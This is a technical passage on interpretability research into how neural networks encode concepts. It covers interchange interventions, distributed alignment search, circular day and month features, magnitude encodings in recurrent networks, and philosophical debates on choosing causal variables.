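*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares units and directions on the same tasks. One task is two-digit addition, where the high-level model has a variable for the carried 1. An experimenter runs the language model on 17 + 25, but replaces the part of its state that may encode the carry with the value that part has when the model runs on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If that part encodes the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements that give the predicted answer.

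Directions trained to maximize this accuracy did best, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than single coordinates. The comparison somewhat favors directions, because the method for finding them could build new ones, while the method for coordinates could only select from those that existed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-linear projections later improved on these results. However, only one team entered that part of the competition, and a more flexible projection can score higher without matching the network's own encoding more closely.

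Recent theory explains why directions form and why they are rarely exact. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider images that vary in shape and color. One can measure the direction from circles to squares among red images and again among blue ones. If the two directions are parallel, shape has a perfectly linear encoding. For a simplified two-layer linear network, they prove that the cosine of the angle between the directions ends up at

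(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and color in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape's own effect, and ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If the targets are separate labels for shape and color, ν_y is 0 and the directions become parallel. If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6, an angle of about 53°. A direction for shape learned from red images would then identify shape poorly in blue ones.

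Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common non-linear functions to each unit reduces this alignment. They find the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. So the operation that gives MLP neurons a privileged basis also makes linear encodings less exact.

Many concepts appear to need more than one direction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a variant of the sparse autoencoder that groups directions into blocks, so that each concept can have several dimensions. They first tested it on artificial data made by adding circles, spheres and other known shapes. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. On DINOv3, they allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, but the average block used about three. The method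 assumes that each concept occupies a linear subspace, so it cannot show whether some concepts do not.

Fel and colleagues also reinterpret a famous example of concepts in single units, the InceptionV1 neurons that each detect curves within a narrow range of orientations. A single block covers all the orientations. As a curve turns through 360°, the block's activation traces a closed loop. Three components, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn, account for 89% of the activation's variation. Setting the variable "orientation" would therefore require setting the whole family of neurons.

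Loops like this can arise without learning. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, found that changing an object's hue moves the activations of image models along a similar loop. The pattern was even stronger in an untrained network, so much of it comes from the images and the architecture, and finding a loop does not show that the network uses it.

### Circles for days and months

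A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane. A rotation can align that plane with two coordinate axes, and both coordinates can go into one cluster. Circular features therefore do not require a non-linear map, although they do rule out giving each concept a single direction.

The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for irreducible features with several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if a rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. They sorted the directions from a sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and scored each group for irreducibility. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th,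 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. The language model Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

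*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) challenges that last suggestion. The same shifts occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation for the day halfway towards that of a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by more than an hour.

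After Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words cause equally in all seven days, the activations in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters with few activations between them. A smooth curve through the seven days therefore passes through activations that the model rarely produces.

They also found that prompts expressing doubt between two days moved the activation towards the center of the circle. A non-linear map might be useful here. If the angle encodes the day and the distance from the center encodes confidence, the two concepts share a plane, and polar coordinates would separate them but no rotation would. However, this result only shows where activations lie, not that the model uses that distance to determine its confidence.

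### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B stores months on a circle but doesn't add six months to August by moving halfway around it. The circle is present at the word "August". At the end of the question, in layer 18, the model combines the month with the number of months to add, but no circle of months appears there until layers 22 to 25.

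When asked which month is six months after August, the model computes an ordinary sum at layer 18, 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts it to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the part of the activations that encodes the result from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. With the August question, the model should then answer 14 to the addition problem. Such predictions were right in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large as correct.

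The model encodes the sum as a point on each of several small circles. On the circle with period 5, 14 and 19 are at the same point because both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The other main periods are 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Most of this encoding is done by 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

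The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. One neuron tracks numbers by their last digit, so it responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Without knowing this, one might think the neuron had unrelated meanings.

Whether units form clean clusters here depends on the choice of high-level variables. If the high-level model of the calculation has one variable for each remainder, each variable has its own group of neurons. A single variable for the resulting month would need all of these groups together. The groups also write to perpendicular directions in the residual stream, so remainders encoded in separate units are encoded in separate directions a step later.

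### Positions stored by magnitude

The clearest known case of a non-linear encoding comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single list of activations as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. They then tried to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence without changing the others.

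They tested three hypotheses about the encoding. Each position might have its own subspace, or each pair of neighboring symbols might. Alternatively, a symbol might have the same direction in every position, with its position encoded by the size of its contribution. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence:

| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
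|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks use magnitude to distinguish positions in the sequence, much like the clinic encoding h₁ = W + R/10. As a network reads the sequence, it adds each new symbol to its memory at a smaller scale than the last. When it repeats the sequence, the largest contribution determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts it from memory, which leaves the second symbol's contribution as the largest. To change a symbol, the experimenters subtract its vector and add the new symbol's vector, both at the scale for that position. Like the subtraction that worked in the clinic's network, this is not a hard intervention.

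Csordás and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of dimensions. Giving every symbol its own direction in every position would take 270 directions, but the magnitude encoding needs only 30, which are far easier to fit into 64 dimensions. The largest network has enough dimensions and stores each position in separate units. Networks trained on the same task can therefore use single units, mixed directions or magnitudes, depending on their size.

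The evidence for a non-linear encoding is that linear interventions fail in the small networks. The success of the magnitude intervention is not enough to show this, because it also works 94% of the time in the largest network, where simpler interventions work perfectly. The search method did not cause the linear interventions to fail, since it found subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. The magnitude encoding also depends on this feedback, so it is unsuitable for a memory that must be read in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models may face similar pressure to encode concepts non-linearly, because they have far more concepts than dimensions, but did not test this.

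### How often does a concept have units to itself?

None of these studies measures how often this happens. The clearest cases are the remainders in Llama's addition and the positions in the largest recurrent network. It seems to be less common in the residual stream, where learned directions outperform single coordinates. However, that comparison covers only a few tasks, and some set of units might still work even where directions do better.

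There is even less evidence on whether units are exclusive to one concept. Experimenters usually test whether a set of units is enough for one task, but they seldom test whether those units also serve other concepts. A narrow high-level model can therefore satisfy the cluster condition in a network where a broader model would not.

Researchers have also tested a narrow range of models and concepts. Much of the recent work on language models uses Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts are mostly days, numbers and grammatical forms, which are easy to vary in a prompt and have known correct values. A concept like a patient's recovery is harder to test because its value depends on many details and people can disagree about borderline cases.

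## How does rotating the coordinates restore separate clusters?

A network that stores concepts as directions breaks the cluster condition when its variables are its neurons. Geiger and colleagues keep the condition but first use an alignment map φ to rewrite the network in new variables. They then look for an ordinary constructive abstraction of the rewritten network.

The state map from the network to the high-level model is then

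τ = π∘φ,

where φ changes coordinates without losing any information. The second map, π, obeys the cluster condition and discards whatever the high-level model leaves out. If φ is a rotation, each cluster of new variables corresponds to a subspace of the original activations, so a concept needs its own subspace but not its own neurons.

### The same network in new variables

The new variables need mechanisms. Let F(v) be the result of applying all of the network's mechanisms to a state v. In the rewritten model, the mechanism for a new variable X is

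F*_X(v*) = the X-coordinate of φ(F(φ⁻¹(v*))).

The rewritten model computes each variable X by translating a state v* from the new coordinates back into activations, applying the network's mechanisms, translating the result into the new coordinates, and reading off X. Geiger and colleagues call this model the bijective translation of the network under φ.

Their example is a 20° rotation. A version with simple numbers appears in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a 20° rotation:

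h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, of about 0.08. Let φ rotate the hidden neurons back by 20°, giving new variables y₁ and y₂. The formula then yields these mechanisms:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂, and output = 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8.

The answers are the same as before, but each hidden variable now depends on only one input. An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately and then combines them is a constructive abstraction of the rewritten network, with clusters {y₁} and {y₂}.

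Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation of the original model. For each hard intervention on the new variables, they define a matching operation on the network: apply the old mechanisms, translate the result with φ, overwrite the chosen coordinates, and translate back. Suppose the network settles in state v under this operation. Then

v = φ⁻¹(φ(F(v)) with the chosen coordinates overwritten).

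Applying φ to both sides removes the φ⁻¹. The new mechanisms are defined so that φ(F(v)) equals F*(φ(v)), so φ(v) is a state the rewritten model settles into under the hard intervention. Every step is reversible because φ is invertible.

The theorem holds for any invertible map, even a rotation chosen at random, so it provides no evidence about what a network computes. Any evidence must come from the second step, which is to check whether the new coordinates contain clusters that satisfy the commuting condition.

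### The clinic after rotation

In the clinic's network, the neurons h₁ and h₂ each mix W (recovery) and R (the chart). The map φ that undoes this encoding is

w = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and r = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

This map is a 45° rotation with one axis flipped, but researchers in this field often call any linear map that preserves lengths and angles a "rotation". The clusters are {w} and {r}, and π reads W from w and R from r. Setting the neurons by hand could make w equal to 0.5, which has no meaning in the human's model. Beckers and Halpern require the state map to be defined for every low-level value, whereas Geiger and colleagues allow it to be undefined for some.

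The human's model has nine hard interventions: one that does nothing, four that set both variables and four that set only one. Overwriting individual neurons can achieve only the first five. In the new coordinates all nine are available, since setting W to 1 just means writing 1 to w. Translated back into neurons, that operation is

h₁ ← 1/√2 + (h₁ − h₂)/2 and h₂ ← 1/√2 − (h₁ − h₂)/2,

where the values on the right are those that the network would otherwise have computed. Its effect depends on the starting state:

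| Starting state (W, R) | Neurons before | Neurons after | Change in each neuron | Final state (W, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.71 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, 0) | +0.71 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |

Both neurons rise by 0.71 if the patient has not recovered and stay the same otherwise. R keeps its value in every row. If such operations count as interventions, a certificate for value transfer can cover changes to W where R's own mechanism still determines its value.

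### Why a state-dependent change can count as an intervention

Unlike a hard intervention, a soft intervention can replace a mechanism with any function that does not depend on the mechanism it replaces. Setting W while keeping R requires the old mechanisms, because they determine the value of R. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, operations that take a model's old mechanisms and return new ones.

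A small model with variables X and Y shows the difference between a soft intervention and an interventional. Y is true when X is greater than 5. A soft intervention could replace this mechanism with one that makes Y true when X is at most 5, while an interventional could negate whatever mechanism Y has. Both produce the same model when applied once. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original model.

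Without restrictions, interventionals include every way of turning one model into another with the same variables. One of them negates Y's mechanism and makes X equal to 6 if Y is true and 0 otherwise. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true, so no state satisfies both equations.

Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that combine in the same way as hard interventions, which have two properties:

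- Settings of different variables commute. Setting W and then R gives the same result as setting R and then W.
- A later setting of the same variable overrides an earlier one. Setting W to 1 and then to 0 gives the same result as just setting it to 0.

With these two rules, we can simplify any sequence of settings by deleting each setting that a later one overrides and putting the rest in a fixed order. For example, "set W to 1, set R to 0, set W to 0" becomes "set W to 0, set R to 0". Geiger and colleagues prove that operations governed by these rules behave exactly like hard interventions on some set of variables. They call such a set of operations an intervention algebra.

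The clinic's operations pass both tests. From the state (0, 0), setting W and R to 1 in either order brings the neurons to (1.41, 0). Subtracting 0.71 from both neurons, which earlier turned a recovered patient into an unrecovered one, fails the second test. If W starts at 1, the first subtraction makes it 0, but a second makes it −1, which has no meaning in the human's model.

Researchers often steer language models in a similar way, by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Geiger and colleagues note that steering can produce activations that no input would produce. Researchers can therefore learn from steering how to control a network without learning how it reasons.

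An intervention algebra can also arise without a rotation. In another of their examples, a variable holds a whole number, and each operation sets one of its digits. Setting the tens digit to 0 changes 472 to 402 and 518 to 508, so the size of the change depends on the current number. Operations on different digits still commute, and when two operations set the same digit, the later one overrides the earlier one. The digits therefore behave as separate variables, although they share a single low-level variable and no linear map separates them.

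Geiger and colleagues call any variables that an invertible map makes available in this way "modular features". Their definition also allows non-linear maps, because they consider it too restrictive to assume that every concept is encoded linearly.

### Testing an alignment by swapping activations

To set a high-level variable in a trained network, an experimenter must know which activations represent which value. Interchange interventions, such as the swap of the carried 1 in the addition task, solve this problem by copying a cluster's activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The copied activations should represent the value the variable takes when the high-level model runs on the source input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares the two outputs.

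If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed, then measures only how often the network's ordinary answers match the high-level model's.

Suppose someone skips the rotation in the 20° network and assigns h₁ to the first input and h₂ to the second. Each neuron is above 0.5 exactly when its input is 1, so an experimenter who only read the neurons would find nothing wrong. This test detects the error when we swap the first variable, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model then has two true inputs and answers "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26 and the answer is "false".

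The same swap works in the rotated coordinates. Replacing y₁ gives (1, 1), which corresponds to neuron activations of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08. The experimenter transplants only the part of the activations along one direction, which Geiger and colleagues call a distributed interchange intervention.

Swapping h₁ fails for only the pair above out of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so IIA is 94% for the neuron and 100% for the rotated coordinate. An alignment can score highly and still be wrong about how the network combines its variables. IIA is also an average, so it can be high even if the rare failures are serious. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt developed an alternative definition of approximate abstraction that uses the largest error instead.

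### How distributed alignment search finds a rotation

In the clinic and the 20° network, we know the right rotation because we know how the network encodes its concepts. For a trained network, someone has to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples of swaps:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, for each high-level variable.
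2. Pick a base input and a source input, and use the high-level model to compute the output that the swap should produce.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations of the chosen layer.
4. In the rotated base activations, replace the k coordinates for the chosen variable with those from the source.
5. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the output with the prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

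Training repeats the last five steps over many pairs of inputs and adjusts only the rotation. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own k coordinates, and one swap can use values from several source inputs.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to a short formula. Let the columns of A be k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the variable's subspace. The new activations are

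h_new = h_base + AAᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Here AAᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. In the clinic, the subspace for W is the single direction (1, 1)/√2. Suppose the base is (W, R) = (0, 1), with neurons at (0.71, −0.71), and the source is (1, 0), with neurons at (0.71, 0.71). The difference is (0, 1.41), and the part along W's direction is (0.71, 0.71). Adding this to the base gives (1.41, 0), which encodes W = 1 from the source and R = 1 from the base.

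DAS learns a rotation instead of searching over groups of neurons, which quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million possible groups of 16, and testing them all at one second each would take about 19 years. Geiger and colleagues learned a rotation for the same task in 502 seconds.

Gradient descent can still settle on a poor rotation, so the researchers ran each search three times and kept the best result. They also had to choose the layer and the number of dimensions themselves. Because any subspace that produces the right outputs scores well in training, DAS may find one that the network does not normally use.

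### Equality and entailment

The first test of DAS used the equality task described earlier, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or if neither does. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to solve it perfectly, including on objects it had not seen in training. They then tested whether a layer of the network contains a separate variable for each pair.

The second test used the language model BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so not playing sitars does not imply not playing instruments. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first sentence's word implies the second's.

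For comparison, they converted each learned rotation into the closest assignment of whole neurons. The table gives the best IIA in any layer, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Task | High-level variables | Learned rotation | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Whether each pair matches | 100% | 73% |
| Equality | Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 60% |
| Equality | Identity of the first object | 55% | 48% |
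| Sentences | Negation and word entailment | 100% | 51% |
| Sentences | Word entailment only | 100% | 47% |
| Sentences | Identity of one word | 96% | 50% |

The perfect scores came from the first layer of the equality network and the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. In the equality network, the score for both variables fell to 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, though Denis Sutter and colleagues later reran this experiment with more flexible maps. The low scores for the first object's identity show that DAS could not make every high-level model fit.

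The comparison with neurons is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The neurons closest to a good rotation may not be the best neurons. Geiger and colleagues also searched for neurons separately and reached only 60% for the two equality variables, but they tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. In their smallest network, they could have tested all 12,870 ways to assign eight of the 16 neurons to each variable. They also measured the reported DAS scores on the same examples they used to train the rotation.

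Geiger and colleagues found a difference between the two perfect alignments by holding the first rotation fixed and training a second one within the subspace for a single variable. In the equality network, they looked for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for "the first pair matches". The IIA was about 51%, so that subspace apparently encodes the relation without identifying the object. Inside BERT's subspace for word entailment, they found the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%.

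Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT's subspace stores the two words themselves. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so IIA can be perfect even if the network has not yet computed the relation. A high IIA for "the patient has recovered" could likewise come from a subspace that stores test results and symptoms, from which later layers compute whether the patient has recovered.

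DAS was also tested on untrained networks, whose accuracy on the equality task was no better than chance. It could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, DAS found random structure that let it partly control the output. The risk of a spurious alignment therefore grows with the number of dimensions DAS can search.

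### Price brackets in Alpaca

Those networks were small or specially trained for one task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows general instructions. They asked it to say "yes" if a price fell within a stated range and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

Their version, Boundless DAS, also removes the need to choose the number of dimensions in advance. It gives each high-level variable a band of rotated coordinates with blurred edges. Training moves the edges and gradually sharpens them, until each coordinate is either inside a band or outside it. Successful searches needed only 5–10% of the coordinates for each variable.

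Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task. One has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Suppose that the base price is too low and the source price is above its own lower limit. Swapping this variable should change the answer from "no" to "yes", even though the base prompt still contains the low price. The results for the four algorithms were:

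| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Price is above the lower limit; price is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a whole | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others, and their margin over a random rotation is also larger. IIA can exceed the model's ordinary accuracy because some swaps correct a mistake.

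The strongest evidence came from reusing a rotation in new conditions. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 95%, equal to the model's accuracy. In separate tests of the algorithm with both limits, IIA was 83% both when they added irrelevant text to the prompts and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

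An untrained network of the same size failed such tests. Boundless DAS achieved an IIA of up to 69% on this network, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. When Wu and colleagues reused those rotations in new conditions, IIA fell to 0%. A rotation's success on new prompts is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on the original ones.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues point out that the network may encode the variable non-linearly or use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

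### Different algorithms for different inputs

Researchers still use DAS, for example to study how language models choose pronouns (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026) and how they handle grammar across languages (*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026). Other recent work examines how to interpret intermediate IIA scores. A score of 70% could mean that the high-level model is roughly right for every input, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others.

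In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and found a gradual transition between algorithms. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, although X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z. They suggest that X + Y fitted better because the network processes its input from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it reaches Y.

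They therefore assigned different algorithms to different inputs. For each algorithm, they recorded which pairs of inputs allowed successful swaps in both directions, one direction or neither. A program then built large groups of inputs within which one algorithm reached a chosen IIA. Inputs that fitted no group went to a trivial model, which has a single variable for the final answer and does not describe how the network computes it.

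They also tried this on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but the best combination covered 88%. When they required only 80%, each algorithm covered all 64. An algorithm can therefore score at least 80% across all inputs even if the program finds no failure-free group for it larger than half of them.

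*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly uses successful swaps to separate inputs that an algorithm explains from those it does not. Dividing the inputs this way would let a certificate of value transfer list the inputs on which the two models agree, instead of giving one average score. Pîslar and colleagues could produce a complete list by testing every pair of inputs because their tasks had only 64 and 1,000 inputs. A general-purpose language model has far too many possible inputs to test every pair.

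## Does the cluster condition rest on an arbitrary choice of variables?

The clinic's network has separate clusters for W (recovery) and R (the chart) if its variables are the rotated coordinates w and r, but not if they are the neurons h₁ and h₂. The network is the same in both cases, and we can compute either pair from the other. So whether an abstraction is constructive depends on which variables we use to write the low-level model. If nothing favors one choice of variables over another, an abstraction can pass or fail the cluster condition merely because of notation.

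### Particles or densities

Wentworth raised this objection in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* with the example of a fluid. One can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every particle, or by the densities of mass and momentum at fixed points in space. Wentworth treats the two descriptions as equivalent, but their causal structures differ. Any particle might collide with any other, so the equation for one particle has to include all of them. The density at a point depends only on nearby densities a moment earlier.

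Suppose the high-level model describes the density in larger regions. If the low-level variables are densities at points, a region's cluster is the set of points inside it. If the variables are particles, the region has no fixed cluster, because particles enter and leave. Wentworth suggested that the definition could let clusters depend on the state, so a region's cluster would be the particles in it at the time.

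He later withdrew the example because the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particle model. One obstacle is that particles are conserved. Suppose there are 100 particles and the high-level variables count those in each of three regions. The counts always add up to 100, so no arrangement of particles gives counts of 50, 50 and 50, yet a τ-abstraction must be able to reach every combination of high-level values. A hard intervention also cannot set one count alone, because it fixes no count unless it places every particle, and then it fixes all three.

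The two descriptions also allow different interventions. Someone who can set densities directly can double the density at one point without changing it anywhere else, which no rearrangement of the particles can do. The fluid is therefore not strictly one model in two notations, whereas the clinic is, because its rotation is invertible for every pair of activations.

### Local in one description, spread out in another

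Philosophers of science had already met this problem outside neural networks. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂, which stay where they are unless someone moves them. He then defines

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

Anyone who knows C and D can work out the positions. C and D also keep their values unless someone changes them, so the equations are equally simple in both descriptions. But the two descriptions disagree about which actions affect only one variable:

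| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 1 | −2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Setting P₁ changes both C and D, and setting C moves both particles. There is no mathematical reason to treat the variables in one description as more real than those in the other.

Physics might give a reason to prefer the positions, because the particles are in different places. Setting C without changing D would require moving both particles at the same moment, by amounts that depend on both positions, and no signal could travel fast enough to coordinate this reliably. Spirtes grants that this may make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that the argument extends to most causal research. A prediction about an intervention applies even if the intervention happens by accident, and real actions often don't match the variables researchers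 chose. One drug might change only LDL, while another changes total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL. Many variables also have no separate locations, such as GDP and inflation, which are both properties of a whole economy.

The argument from location is weak for an artificial network. A program can read a whole layer of activations before it writes anything, so setting w while preserving r is almost as easy as setting h₁.

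The choice of variables still has practical consequences. If P₁ and P₂ are independent and have equal variance, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and no hidden variable affects both. Spirtes applies the same mixture to a system in which one variable causes another, and gets two variables that affect each other. Standard methods for inferring causes from data become less reliable or less informative in such cases.

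Frederick Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes' result to linear models in general and explores how far a preference for simpler systems, or the ability to intervene, could help choose between descriptions. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Likewise, P₁ looks like an odd mixture to anyone who starts from C and D, since P₁ = (2C − D)/3.

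Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. One criterion associated with his work is independent fixability, which requires that interventions can set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. A model with LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as separate variables would fail, because any two of them determine the third. C and D satisfy this criterion, and so do the positions.

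The criterion does not clearly settle the clinic's case either, since a program can write any two numbers to either pair of variables. It favors w and r only if we limit the count to values that the network itself produces. The variables h₁ and h₂ each take three such values but occur in only four of the nine possible combinations, while w and r each take two and occur in all four.

Rice (2025) argues in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* that researchers should choose variables according to the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. In a neural network, this criterion rules out very few choices, because researchers can record every activation and convert the activations to any coordinates they like.

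### Which actions count as interventions?

Spirtes gives another example that shows why the choice matters for values. Translated to the clinic, it adds a variable E, which is 1 if the chart is wrong. Any two of W, R and E determine the third, so each pair describes the clinic completely. Suppose that a patient has recovered but the chart lists them as ill, and someone sets E to 0:

| Variables in the model | What stays fixed | Result |
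|---|---|---|
| W and E | The patient's health | The chart now lists the patient as recovered |
| R and E | The chart | The patient is ill again |

"Set E to 0" is therefore ambiguous until we specify the other variable. Someone who cares about recovery would be indifferent to one result and horrified by the other. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. By that standard, setting E is not a well-defined way to study effects on W.

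Experiments do not automatically resolve such disputes. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until A has its usual distribution, and she concludes that she was right.

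Sofia counts an action as the intended intervention only if the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every experimental test. They also show that the rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the effect that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
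- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on what else is on the list of interventions.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's causal graph forbids does not count as an intervention.

We have to give up at least one of these to make a causal model testable. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified cholesterol model, in which a unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model with only total cholesterol can fit the observational data perfectly, and it predicts that one extra unit of cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by one unit actually raises the score by 2. This refutes the model if raising LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, which it does not under Sofia's rule.

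A certificate for value transfer has the same weakness if its list of interventions includes only those that turned out as predicted. Someone has to choose the list, and the variables that define it, before seeing the results.

### Which changes of variables preserve clusters?

Some changes of variables are harmless. For example, rotating two neurons within the same cluster leaves the cluster intact. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove exactly which changes are harmless. They start from a deterministic low-level model whose variables form fixed clusters, which they call blocks, and consider hard interventions that set whole clusters. They then rewrite the model with an invertible map T, which gives a bijective translation.

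They prove that every constructive abstraction on those clusters remains constructive exactly when

T = σ∘D.

Here D applies a separate invertible map within each cluster. The permutation σ then reorders the variables, moving each one only to a position with the same set of possible values. Each cluster moves with its variables, which can end up scattered among those of other clusters.

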